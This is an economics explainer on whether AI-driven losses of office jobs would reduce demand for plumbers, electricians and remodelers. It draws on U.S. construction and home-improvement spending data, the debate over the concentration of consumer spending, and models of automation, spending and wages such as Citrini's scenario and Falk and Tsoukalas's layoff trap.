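# If Automation Displaces Knowledge Workers, Who Pays the Tradespeople? Effects on Wages and Wealth

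## Who pays for manual trades, and how much office work has been lost so far

The manual trades are skilled hands-on occupations such as plumbing, electrical work, carpentry, roofing, heating and vehicle repair. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes over tasks that office workers used to do, people choosing a career are often told that a trade is safe, since software can draft a contract but cannot replace a water heater. That advice does not address who pays for the work. A plumber's customers include the lawyers, analysts and project managers whose jobs are at risk, and if they lose their salaries, the plumber may lose some income too.

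Suppose an accountant loses her job and cancels a $20,000 bathroom remodel. The remodeler earns less that year and puts off buying a van, so the van dealer earns less too. How far these losses spread depends on the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of an extra or lost dollar of income that a household spends or stops spending. A household that loses $1,000 a month and cuts its spending by $600 has an MPC of 0.6. The MPC varies widely between kinds of income. The consultancy RSM estimates that a dollar of stock-market gains leads to only about 0.8 cents of consumer spending. The effect on total spending therefore depends on who ends up with the accountant's salary.

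Aggregate demand is the total spending of households, firms, governments and foreign buyers. If the accountant's firm spends her old salary on a new warehouse, aggregate demand stays the same, but the work goes to an industrial electrician rather than a bathroom fitter. If the firm instead pays the money out as a dividend, the money becomes capital income, which also includes profits, interest, rents and gains in the value of assets. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If a country earns $100 billion and workers receive $55 billion of it, the labor share is 55 percent. It falls if firms replace staff with software and keep the savings.

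### The customers

No official series divides trade work by customer. Construction statistics come closest. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026), American construction spending for the first nine months of 2026 comes to $1,650 billion. New housing made up 24 percent of that and improvements to private homes 17 percent. Businesses and other private organizations, which build offices, factories, power plants and lately data centers, accounted for 34 percent, and government for the remaining 25 percent. (The home-improvement figure is a remainder, the private residential total minus new houses and apartments. It was between 5 and 6 percent lower than in the same months of 2025, a fall that high interest rates and slow home sales could explain without any help from AI.)

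By these figures, almost 60 percent of construction spending comes from buyers other than households. That probably makes the trades look less dependent on household spending than they are. The totals include steel, concrete and highways as well as electricians' wages. They cover structures and improvements, so service calls such as clearing a blocked drain are barely counted, and vehicle repair is left out. Many business customers also depend on households indirectly, as when a restaurant refits its kitchen because it expects diners.

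The best source on household spending is the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies' *Improving America's Housing 2025* (2025), which draws on the federal American Housing Survey. Americans spent $609 billion on home improvement and repair in 2023. Of that, $405 billion went to homeowners' improvements, $105 billion to their routine maintenance, and $99 billion to work on rental property. Most of this was paid work, since professionals carried out 84 percent of homeowners' improvements by value.

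High earners spend far more on home improvement than others. Homeowners in the top fifth by income, with more than $172,000 a year, spent an average of $10,900 on improvements and maintenance in 2023, against $3,100 for those in the bottom fifth. The trade magazine Hardware Retailing, summarizing an industry study, reports that the top fifth accounts for half of all home-improvement spending and the bottom 40 percent for 15 percent. The two sources are consistent, since high earners are also more likely to own a home.

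Spending on big projects is even more concentrated. Owners who spent at least $50,000 accounted for 44 percent of improvement spending nationally, and for 58 to 65 percent in Seattle, New York and San Francisco. In Detroit, Chicago and Cleveland, their share was 24 to 37 percent. A remodeler in Seattle therefore depends more on a small number of well-off households than a remodeler in Cleveland does, and Seattle also has many office jobs that could be lost.

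Spending by older homeowners partly protects the trades from the effects of office job losses. Owners aged 65 and over, most of whom have no salary to lose, accounted for 27 percent of improvement spending in 2023, up from 14 percent two decades earlier. But mid-career owners, aged 35 to 54, still accounted for 41 percent and spent the most per household.

Homeowners paid for 76 percent of improvement projects mainly with cash from savings, and for only 5 percent mainly by borrowing against the house. A family that has lost a salary lives on those same cash savings, so it has less left for projects such as new windows.

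### Work that can wait and work that cannot

Homeowners need a plumber for a burst pipe even if they have lost their jobs, but they can put off a kitchen remodel for years. The Harvard center's categories for the $405 billion that homeowners spent on improvements roughly follow this distinction. Replacing parts that keep a house safe and working, such as roofs, windows and heating systems, accounted for 49 percent, and disaster repairs for another 6 percent. Discretionary projects such as kitchen and bathroom remodels and room additions made up 30 percent. Outdoor work such as fences and landscaping, also largely optional, made up 15 percent.

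That makes a little over half of the spending "necessary", but the center describes replacements only as work that owners cannot delay indefinitely, which does not make them urgent. An old furnace can often last another winter, and a roofer can patch a roof that needs replacing. Because they cannot afford repairs, 6 percent of the lowest-income homeowners already live in moderately or severely inadequate housing, nearly double the rate for all owners. Disaster repairs are the safest category for contractors, since insurance settlements covered 68 percent of that spending.

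Total spending on home improvement and repair fell 17 percent from its peak before the Great Recession to its trough. Replacements and discretionary projects had each made up about 40 percent of homeowners' improvements before the crash, but replacements settled at around half afterwards. The aging of American houses contributed to this shift. Schneider's *Aging Properties Need Home Improvements; Many Homeowners Can't Afford Them* reports from Harvard figures that maintenance and replacements make up over 60 percent of spending on homes built before 1960. But the shift also fits the guess that households short of money cancel kitchen remodels and still replace their roofs. If so, a wave of office layoffs would hurt high-end remodelers most and firms that answer emergency calls least.

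### How much of all spending comes from top earners

If a small affluent group does most of the buying, tradespeople's prospects depend heavily on what happens to that group. Economists disagree about how large its share of spending is. Horwich (2026) compares the competing measures in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Hoham and Yang give a separate estimate for the Dallas Fed in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*.

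| Measure of U.S. consumer spending | Top tenth by income | Top fifth by income |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Expenditure Surveys, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 23% (2024) | 35–38% |
| Prototype government series combining the surveys with national accounts | 26% (2023) | no figure |
| Hoham and Yang | no figure | 57% (average, 2020 to mid-2025) |
| Moody's Analytics | 46% (2025) | 59% (third quarter of 2025) |

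The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households what they bought, but people forget purchases, and the richest are the least willing to answer. Its surveys capture less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts. The top fifth receives 47 percent of income in these surveys, compared with 60 percent in the Federal Reserve's survey, which takes more care to reach rich families. Moody's Analytics instead estimates each group's income, infers from changes in wealth how much the group saved, and counts the rest as spending, so any error in its estimate of saving causes an error in its estimate of spending.

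The Berkeley economist Antoine Levy argues that the Moody's figure of 46 percent for the top tenth's share of spending is too high (Advisor Perspectives 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg article). The top tenth receives between 30 and 37 percent of income after taxes and transfers. High earners save more of their income than others do, so their share of spending should be even lower, and 46 percent looks impossible. Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, partly concedes the point. He "wouldn't die on the hill" of the 45 percent figure, but he says the share has risen steadily for decades. That rise is also in doubt. Hoham and Yang, using the Moody's method with a correction for taxes, find only a small increase in the top fifth's share over thirty years, from 53 percent in the 1990s to 57 percent.

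The article's conclusion that Moody's estimate is probably too high and the government surveys' too low seems right. The dispute matters less for the trades, because the top fifth's estimated share of home improvement spending, one half, falls within the range. What the top fifth lives on matters more. Hoham and Yang simulated several mild shocks in a model economy with high and low concentration. With more concentration, a rise in unemployment reduced total spending by less, since rich households rely more on their assets, and a fall in asset returns reduced it by more. Both differences were small. But their labor-market shock was a single year in which unemployment rose from 4 to 6 percent and benefits replaced some of the lost income, so we can learn little from it about a permanent loss of professional careers.

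So far the affluent have kept spending. According to Moody's figures in Fortune (2026), spending by the top fifth grew 4 percent after inflation in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while everyone else's stayed flat.

### Job losses up to late 2026

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job through no fault of their own, because people no longer do the work or because the employer shrinks. By that definition, the American data show surprisingly little displacement, but they do show a shortage of new jobs.

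The estimate that drew the most attention comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and the organization RAISE US. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown 2026), an article about the report on the news site Axios, the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly stopped hiring rather than laying people off. The researchers name causes other than AI, including higher interest rates and the reversal of a pandemic hiring binge.

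The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend line. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, gets about 3 million missing jobs by extending the 2015–2019 growth rate of 1.9 percent a year, though he allows in *Three Million Missing Jobs* that a generous reduction would leave 2 million. The two estimates also seem to cover different sets of jobs, because 3 million is 8 percent of Levanon's projected level and 1.5 million is 4.5 percent of the other. Both measure how far employment is from where it would be if the old growth had continued, not how many jobs AI has taken.

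The timing is awkward for the view that AI started the decline in office work. Employment in what Levanon calls the white-collar core peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, before any employer had replaced anyone with it. By early 2026 it was down 1.9 percent, while other private employment had risen 4.1 percent, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Whatever the cause, output in the same industries kept growing with fewer workers, as one would expect if the labor share in them were falling. The wider job market was in decent shape in June, partly because the most threatened occupations make up a small share of all employment, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026).

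The strongest evidence that AI is involved concerns young workers. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen compare employment in occupations with many tasks that AI can do ("exposed" occupations) with employment in the others. Their August 2026 revision puts the gap at 19 percent for workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Meng and Chen (2026) report this figure in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* and list several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks once the researchers control for education, and part of it predates generative AI. Young workers in exposed jobs also lost ground in the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when AI was not a factor. Another economist, Tucker, finds a 12.4 percent decline for those aged 22 to 24 and attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

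Most studies of the whole workforce find no clear effect. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025), for example, reported that Yale's Budget Lab saw no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Meng and Chen calculate how much job loss could go undetected in such studies. In the surveys they use, workers report using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours by it, or roughly 0.36 hours saved for each hour of use. In the extreme case, where every saved hour becomes lost employment, an occupation that does 10 percent of its work with AI would lose about 3.6 percent of its jobs. When Meng and Chen rerun the Budget Lab's comparison, they can rule out only losses above about 3.9 percent for such an occupation, so the extreme case remains possible. It also remains possible in their rerun of a comparison by Chandar,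 where the limit is 4.5 percent and the extreme case is 3.5 percent.

These data don't show that the jobs are gone, since they are also compatible with no loss. The margin in the Budget Lab comparison is small, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results, so slightly better data might rule out the extreme case in which all the saved time became lost jobs. Even then, most of it could have. Surveys of workers' own AI use also miss tasks that software does without an employee.

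The age of the people affected may matter more to the trades than their number. Homeowners under 35 account for only 8 percent of improvement spending, so young graduates who can't find office jobs would probably have spent little on remodeling anyway. Owners aged 45 and over account for about 71 percent, and a hiring slump does less harm to people who are settled in a job or retired. If the slump lasts, it will affect the trades later, because fewer of today's graduates will buy houses.

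There are three main views of what will happen to the trades if large numbers of mid-career households lose their salaries. The first is that the lost pay will shrink demand for everyone's work, including the trades'. The second is that the money saved on salaries will go to other buyers, and the trades will gain because AI makes everything else cheaper but not their work. The third is that displaced workers will take up the trades themselves and push pay down, however many customers remain.

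## The view that lost salaries will shrink demand for everyone's work

On this view, when a firm replaces staff with software, those workers have less to spend at other businesses, so a plumber can lose work even if no machine can ever fix a pipe.

The worry is about two centuries old. In 1819 the Swiss economist Sismondi argued that workers who lose their wages to machines stop buying what the machines make. Two years later David Ricardo, who had thought machinery good for everyone, added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that it could hurt workers. Martin Ford applied Sismondi's argument to software in *The Lights in the Tunnel*. Most economists have sided with John Maynard Keynes, who granted that technological unemployment was painful but called it a "temporary phase of maladjustment" (quoted in Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, *Robots*, 2015). So anyone who holds the pessimistic view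 has to explain why displaced workers would not find other work and start spending again, as they have before.

### Citrini's scenario

The most detailed popular version of this view is CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (February 2026). Citrini, which writes for investors, presents it as an imaginary memo dated June 30, 2028, and calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Its figures for 2027 and 2028 are invented, and several of its figures for the present are rough assumptions.

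In the story, by mid-2026 companies can build much of the software they used to rent, so they demand discounts or cancel. Software sellers respond by cutting staff and spending some of the savings on AI. Many of them charge per user, so they also lose sales when their clients lay people off. A client that cuts 15 percent of its workforce cancels 15 percent of its licenses. Every business with a large office payroll then starts replacing staff with AI too. Citrini's example is a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI.

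In this scenario, consumer spending hardly moves at first because the people losing their jobs are well paid and can live on savings for two or three quarters. Official figures look normal until those savings run out. Colleagues who still have jobs save more because they expect to be next. Displaced homeowners keep paying the mortgage, but only by giving up discretionary purchases, draining their savings and putting off home maintenance and improvements. By June 2028, house prices have fallen 11 percent in a year in San Francisco and 9 percent in Seattle. Owners who spend at least $50,000 account for well over half of all home-improvement spending in both cities, so remodelers there would have a lot to lose.

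In the scenario, displaced professionals also take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce searches for six months and then drives for Uber, earning $45,000. Hundreds of thousands of people make similar moves, which pushes down pay in service and gig work. Job openings collapse in software, finance and consulting but hold up fairly well in construction, health care and the trades. Real wages fall in both groups, so tradespeople become poorer even though they keep their jobs.

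This becomes a spiral rather than an ordinary recession because of how firms that sell to consumers respond. When their sales drop and their margins shrink, they buy more AI and lay off more people to protect those margins. In an ordinary recession falling demand discourages investment, but here weak sales make AI more attractive because it cuts costs. Citrini calls this a loop "with no natural brake". By the date of the memo, unemployment is 10.2 percent, the stock market is 38 percent below its 2026 peak, and the labor share has dropped to 46 percent, from 56 percent in 2024.

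Some of Citrini's assumptions are too strong. It attributes more than 50 percent of consumer spending to the top tenth of earners and about 65 percent to the top fifth. Both figures exceed the Moody's estimates, which are probably already too high. Citrini also assumes that white-collar workers hold half of all jobs. The Burning Glass count of 31.9 million is closer to a fifth of American employment, so Citrini must be using a much wider definition.

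Citrini's central estimate is that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. It attributes about 75 percent of that spending to white-collar workers. If 2 percent of them, chosen at random, lost their jobs and stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. For it to fall by 3 or 4 percent, the people laid off must spend at least twice as much as the average white-collar worker, or those still employed must also cut back sharply. Citrini describes both, and both could happen, but the size of the slump depends on them.

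A bigger gap concerns the money that firms save. Citrini writes that every dollar saved on headcount went into AI, but in its own example the company cuts its payroll by $30 million and raises its AI budget by only $15 million. Whoever owns the other $15 million may spend it, invest it or let it sit. The AI budget also becomes income for other people, including the electricians who wire data centers. Citrini is right that machines don't buy discretionary goods, but the people who own and build them do. The trading firm Citadel Securities has published a reply that takes the opposing view, that spending moves to other buyers.

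Citrini puts the first wave of layoffs in early 2026, but so far employers have mostly slowed hiring, which reduces household income less than layoffs would. Evidence on earlier job losses can help show how long professionals' savings last and whether they fall behind on their mortgages.

### Why firms might automate too much even if they see the problem

Companies might not hold back from layoffs even if they can see that the layoffs will destroy their customer base. *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, uses a model to show why. The model covers a group of competing firms, called a sector, that sell the same product. Each firm has the same number of tasks and decides what share of them to give to AI.

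| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage for a task that a person does | 1.00 |
| c | Cost of the same task when AI does it | 0.30 |
| s = w − c | Firm's saving on each automated task | 0.70 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the sector's products | 0.50 |
| η | Share of a lost wage that a displaced worker gets back through a new job, benefits or other sources | 0.30 |
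| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales the whole sector loses for each automated task | 0.35 |
| N | Number of firms | 7 |
| k | How steeply the cost of fitting AI into the business rises as a firm automates more | 1.00 |

If a firm automates a task that pays a worker $1, the worker gets 30 cents back from a new job or benefits and is 70 cents worse off. The worker would have spent half of that 70 cents on the sector's products, so the sector loses 35 cents in sales. The firm saves 70 cents. With seven firms sharing the market, it loses only 5 cents in sales (ℓ/N), and its six rivals lose the other 30.

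So each firm weighs a saving of 70 cents against a loss of 5 cents and keeps automating until the rising cost of integrating AI uses up the difference. This happens when the firm has automated a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, or 65 percent. If the seven firms had a single owner, that owner would count all 35 cents of lost sales and stop at (s − ℓ)/k, or 35 percent. The chosen rate exceeds the jointly best rate by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, here 30 percentage points. This gap grows with the number of firms, because each one bears a smaller part of the lost sales. With a very large number of firms, the chosen rate approaches 70 percent, twice the best rate.

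In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, owners and workers are both worse off when firms automate 65 percent of tasks rather than 35 percent. By their formulas, automating 35 percent would raise each firm's profit by about 6 cents for every dollar of its original wage bill. At 65 percent the gain shrinks to less than 2 cents, and with a very large number of firms it disappears. Workers' income, including what they recover elsewhere, falls by about 25 percent at the lower rate and 46 percent at the higher one.

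The trap is easiest to see without integration costs, when a firm automates either everything or nothing. Suppose AI costs 60 cents for a task that paid $1, displaced workers recover none of their pay, and workers spend all their income in the sector. Automating a task then saves the firm 40 cents but removes $1 of sales from the sector. With two firms, each bears 50 cents of that loss, which is more than the saving, so neither automates. With three, each bears 33 cents, so all of them automate everything, and each ends up 60 cents per task poorer than if none had. Promising each other to hold back does not help, because a firm that keeps its promise still loses sales to its rivals' layoffs and gives up the savings. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, sees this as an example of Marx's idea that competition forces firms into choices that make sense for each firm but ruin them all.

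This explains why firms would keep Citrini's loop going even if none of them were shortsighted. But the basic model assumes that the wage stays fixed however many people lose their jobs, and that owners spend none of their profits on the sector's products. The extent of the damage depends heavily on these two simplifications.

Falk and Tsoukalas relax both. If wages fall as workers lose their jobs, human labor becomes cheaper and firms automate less. In the example, a wage of 50 cents instead of $1 would reduce the saving per task from 70 cents to 20. The gap between the chosen and the best rate of automation remains, because each firm still bears only its own part of the lost sales. Wages could in principle fall so close to the cost of AI that no firm automates, but then even people who kept their jobs would have little to spend. A remodeler may get no more work from a client on half pay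 than from one who is unemployed.

The assumption about owners matters more for the trades. If owners spend some of their profits on the sector's products, part of the lost demand returns. In the example, automating a task saves a firm 70 cents and removes 35 cents of sales. Leaving integration costs aside, owners who spent half of that 70 cents in the sector would replace all the lost sales. With integration costs included, firms would still automate 61 percent of tasks when 35 percent would be jointly best, but a plumber would suffer from too few customers, not from too much automation. Owners cannot replace the lost sales when those exceed the saving, as in the three-firm case, where the saving is 40 cents and the lost spending is $1.

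The result that firms automate at twice the best rate does not by itself show that demand collapses. Owners must also spend much less of what they gain than workers would have spent. RSM's very low estimate of spending out of stock-market gains is some evidence that they would. But a rise in share values is different from a dividend or a new factory, and how much of the money from saved salaries gets spent is an empirical question.

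Several other features of the model push in one direction or the other:

- AI that produces more per task widens the gap, because each firm hopes to take customers from the others. All of them expand equally and nobody gains market share. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the extra output also lowers prices, so buyers get more for each dollar, and that their measure of welfare leaves this out.
- The model has only one sector. In the example workers spend the other half of their income elsewhere, on plumbers among others, and the model ignores those losses. Falk and Tsoukalas expect layoffs in one sector to reduce sales in the others, which would make the problem worse.
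- η can exceed 1 if displaced workers find better-paid jobs, and then firms automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas mention the construction of data centers and power supplies as a possible source of such jobs, though they note that workers displaced in the past usually suffered large and lasting losses.

They do not claim that firms are already in the trap. As evidence of it, they would look for falling profits in industries that are laying off large numbers of people, since in standard models a technology that cuts costs raises profits. They say that layoffs have not yet been big or fast enough to test this, and suggest looking first at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks.

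### Which policies work in the model

Most of the usual remedies fail because they don't change a firm's decision about whether to automate the next task. A universal basic income, paid to everyone whether employed or not, raises spending by a fixed amount, so firms earn more whatever they do and automate as much as before. A proportional tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because the choice that gives the highest profit before the tax also gives the highest profit after it.

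Giving workers shares in the firm helps a little, because it returns some of the savings from automation to people who spend money in the sector. In the seven-firm example, giving workers all the profits would lower the automation rate only from 65 to 61 percent. No firm would do this alone, since it would give up its profits and recover only a fraction of them in sales. An agreement among some of the firms would also have a limited effect. If four of the seven acted together, each would cut automation to 50 percent, but the other three would stay at 65 percent. Each member would also be tempted to cheat, because rivals cannot easily check how much of its work it has automated.

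Better retraining, wage insurance or severance pay does more, since it raises η. If displaced workers recovered 65 percent of their lost pay instead of 30, the gap would halve. Firms would automate 67.5 percent of tasks instead of 65, but the best rate would rise from 35 to 52.5 percent. If workers recovered all their lost pay, the gap would vanish and the best rate would be 70 percent.

In the model, only a tax on each automated task closes the gap fully, if it equals the sales that other firms lose when the task is automated. In the example, the tax is 30 cents, which makes firms stop automating at 35 percent. Governments would have to measure automation inside companies, and firms could move the work abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas concede that preventing such moves would require coordination between countries.

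The verdict on basic income has drawn the sharpest reply, from the writer Scott Santens. He supports the automation tax in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (Santens, 2026) but disputes the rest in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*. He argues that a basic income also raises η, which by the model's own logic narrows the gap. He also objects that people with a secure income choose to buy different things, such as live music and handmade goods, and that the model treats human and AI work as identical.

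Santens is only partly right on the first point. A payment that everyone receives does not reduce the income a worker loses when a job disappears, which is what η measures. It could raise η indirectly, for instance by letting people search longer for a good job or pay for a course. The second point is stronger, and it matters for the trades, because a model in which people and AI make the same product leaves out work that only people can do.

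A June 2026 revision of the paper also covers an economy in which AI can do almost everything. According to Soranarak (2026), in *Paper Review*, the tax loses its purpose there, and the remedy becomes a basic income funded from profits, which also benefits firms by rebuilding their customer base. Once the saving is large enough and integration costs are low enough, the chosen automation rate and the jointly best rate both reach 100 percent, which leaves no gap for a tax to close. Lost wages are then at their highest, so people need another source of money to spend.

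### What happens if owners already have enough

Falk and Tsoukalas ask whether firms automate more than is good for them. Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, asks whether a huge technical advance could leave an economy producing less than before.

The economist Imas starts with a parable he got from Tom Cunningham. The island in it has 100 workers and 10 owners, who eat fish and coconuts. The workers spend everything they earn, while each owner eats 10 of each a day and wants no more. When someone invents nets that catch fish by themselves, the workers move to the coconut groves. They still earn wages and fish is cheap, so they may be better off. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts, and the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day. The machines could supply 10,000, but nobody has a reason to run them at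 full capacity or build more.

Lasting harm begins only with the second invention, because automation in fishing does no lasting damage while the coconut groves still need people. A plumber's work today looks more like work in the groves before the second machine, so the parable supports the pessimists only if robots can eventually do the trades as well, or if the trades cannot employ the people who leave offices.

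The formal version uses the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of each dollar earned that people spend. In Imas's model, output equals total spending, which is the MPC times income plus a baseline amount that does not depend on income. Output is therefore the baseline divided by (1 − MPC), where the MPC is the average over all income in the economy. Imas assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners 20 cents. With a labor share of 0.60, the average MPC is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62. With a baseline of 38, output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100.

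Now AI reduces the labor share to 0.05. The average MPC becomes 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235. Prices drop by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so the baseline rises only to about 40. Output is 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52. That is barely half what it was, although the economy could make far more than before, because almost all income now goes to people who do not want to buy more, leaving little for those who do.

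In this model, most of the decline depends on how little baseline spending rises. It would have to double to about 76 to keep output at 100. Even if the labor share fell only from 56 to 46 percent, as in Citrini's scenario, output would drop by about 15 percent under the same formula, unless cheaper goods raised baseline spending by 17 percent. Neither calculation is a forecast, because this version of the model assumes that money owners save disappears.

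In reality, savings can pay for investment, so Imas adds investment to the model. Before AI, investment makes up 15 percent of output. Once the labor share has collapsed, it would have to exceed 50 percent to absorb all of owners' savings. Firms won't build that much capacity without enough customers. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to persuade them, output drops to about 37, lower than in the simple version, because firms also stop replacing equipment.

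Asked directly whether advanced AI will shrink the economy, Imas answers "Probably not", and he points out that he is not a macroeconomist. He has four reasons:

- The labor share would have to fall very far, while even aggressive forecasts of AI progress assume a gradual change, with people keeping an advantage where work calls for physical presence or personal trust.
- People keep finding new things to want. Nobody in 1800 would have predicted spending on air conditioning, foreign travel or video games.
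- If new wants appear, there will also be new products worth investing in, so savings need not lie idle.
- Governments would probably step in before output began to fall, with more social insurance, shorter working weeks or a public fund that pays dividends to citizens.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds. If baseline spending rises 5 percent, as Imas assumes, output falls in his formula once the labor share drops below about 57 percent. In most realistic cases, the economy keeps growing because of new spending and investment, which the other reasons describe. New wants among the rich could include a second kitchen or a heated driveway, which would help a remodeler with wealthy clients more than one who works in ordinary suburbs.

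A simpler objection is that a smaller labor share does not always mean lower total wages. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) discusses an extreme scenario for 2030 from economists at the AI company Anthropic. The labor share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent, but GDP is 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Workers therefore receive 0.452 × 1.324, or about 60 percent, of what GDP would otherwise have been, so their total income is almost unchanged.

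Tabarrok's arithmetic is correct, and it shows that a falling labor share does not have to mean a falling wage bill. But it assumes that GDP has already grown by a third, and the pessimists doubt that anyone will buy the extra output. It also leaves out who earns the wages. If total pay stays the same but moves from lawyers and analysts to people who build data centers, a bathroom fitter could still lose most of her customers.

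### Lower wages, less saving and a poorer next generation

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes an economy in a slower kind of decline. Better software makes later generations poorer because the country ends up with too little capital, not because businesses lack customers.

People in the model live for two periods, working and saving when young and living on their savings when old. Those savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings. According to Imas's summary, the model has two products, corn and prayers. Corn stands for anything that machines and software can make, and prayers stand for services that only people can provide. Some workers can write code, while others can only supply prayers.

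Suppose software begins to last longer. At first coders earn more, since their work stays useful for years, and wages, saving and output rise. But old code piles up and competes with new code, just as a chess program that beats everyone leaves little reason to pay for another. Coders' pay falls, and many of them switch to producing prayers, which lowers pay there too. The trades resemble prayers more than corn, so this fits the view that displaced workers will crowd into the trades. Lower wages mean young people save less, which leaves less capital in the next period, and wages fall again.

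In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below where it began. The capital stock falls by 65 percent, wages by 25 percent and long-run welfare by 16.5 percent. These results depend on young people saving little. With a much higher saving rate, welfare rises permanently. Each period in the simulation lasts 30 to 40 years, so the decline would take generations and governments would have decades to react.

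A companion model by Sachs and colleagues, three of the same four economists, shows the effect on wages more directly. It includes machines that help workers and robots that replace them. When robots become more productive, investors move money out of machines and into robots until both earn the same return. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and produce less, so their wages fall. If a third of the income from traditional production goes to machines and the rest to labor, doubling the productivity of robots reduces wages by about 29 percent. The generation about to retire gains because it earned its wages before they fell and now gets higher returns on its savings. Later generations are worse off unless they save more than half of what they earn.

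This is closer to Ricardo's argument than to Sismondi's. Workers save too little, so the country cannot make enough, whereas in Imas's model owners save too much and goods go unsold. Sachs and colleagues would tax the investment income of retired people and give the money to the young, and they prove that with the right tax every generation is better off than if robots had not improved. Imas favors a public fund that owns shares for all citizens, partly because it would address both problems by giving households money to spend and assets that they could not sell.

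The weak point of the generational models is their assumption that wage earners do all the saving. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) object in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* that most American wage earners live from paycheck to paycheck. If wealthy owners do most of the saving, lower wages need not reduce the capital stock, and higher profits may increase it. In their own models, which assume that wealthy owners do the saving, automation raises income per person by 30 to 240 percent in the long run.

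Workers still fare badly. In the basic model, real wages fall before they rise, and the low-wage phase usually lasts 20 to 50 years or more. When robots replace only less-skilled workers, those workers' wages drop by 26 to 56 percent in the long run while skilled pay rises. AI that replaces office staff might instead lower skilled pay and raise less-skilled pay, but Berg and colleagues did not model that case. They did model a version in which one sector cannot use robots, as the trades cannot at present, and they conclude that the outlook for workers is still not good.

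## The view that spending moves to other buyers and the trades gain

Citrini focuses on the spending that laid-off workers cut. Its critics reply that the employer still has the money it saved on salaries, and unless that money sits idle, someone else will spend it. They add that software can't fit a shower, so some of the money will reach tradespeople, and an hour of their work will buy more than it did before.

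### Where a saved salary goes

Suppose a firm replaces an accountant who earned $100,000 a year with software that costs $30,000. The $30,000 goes to the AI company and its suppliers. The other $70,000 can go to several places:

- Customers may pay less. Rival firms save on accounting too, so competition pushes prices down, and clients have money left over for other things, such as a new roof.
- Owners may earn more. They tend to spend less of an extra dollar than employees do.
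- The firm may invest, for example in a new warehouse. This route leads to the trades most directly.
- The remaining staff may get raises and spend them much as the accountant would have.
- The government taxes the higher profit, and it pays for a quarter of American construction. But it also loses the income and payroll taxes on the old salary, so it may end up with less.

So far the remaining staff seem to get little of the gains. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations that use AI most, with no detectable change in employment. Edlich and Slok infer that firms are keeping the gains by holding down pay. They estimate the total loss at about $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each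 (Fortune, 2026). Senior staff may do better, since researchers at IESE Business School found that starting pay at firms exposed to AI fell most for junior jobs and stayed flat or rose for senior ones.

Apollo found no effect of AI on blue-collar pay, but this is weak evidence about the trades because the study compares occupations that use AI a lot with occupations that use it little. If all tradespeople got a raise because their customers had more money, the comparison would not show it as an effect of AI.

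If workers get little and prices do not fall much, most of the money goes to profits. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes analysts at the Bank of America Institute who see this happening already, with productivity gains going to companies while labor income falls as a share of American GDP. The optimistic view therefore depends mostly on what companies and their owners do with profits.

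### The replies to Citrini

Within days of Citrini's memo, Frank Flight wrote a reply for the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026). Citrini had imagined "Ghost GDP", output that makes the owners of computing power richer but never circulates among consumers. Flight's main argument is that demand cannot collapse while measured output rises. In national accounting, output always equals total spending, so if AI raises output, someone has to spend more.

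He is right about that, but the rule only helps if output rises. In Imas's model of the island with satisfied owners, output falls, which is consistent with the accounts. The rule also holds even if households buy nothing, because statisticians count unsold goods as investment in inventories. A data-center boom can also keep GDP growing while kitchen remodelers have no work.

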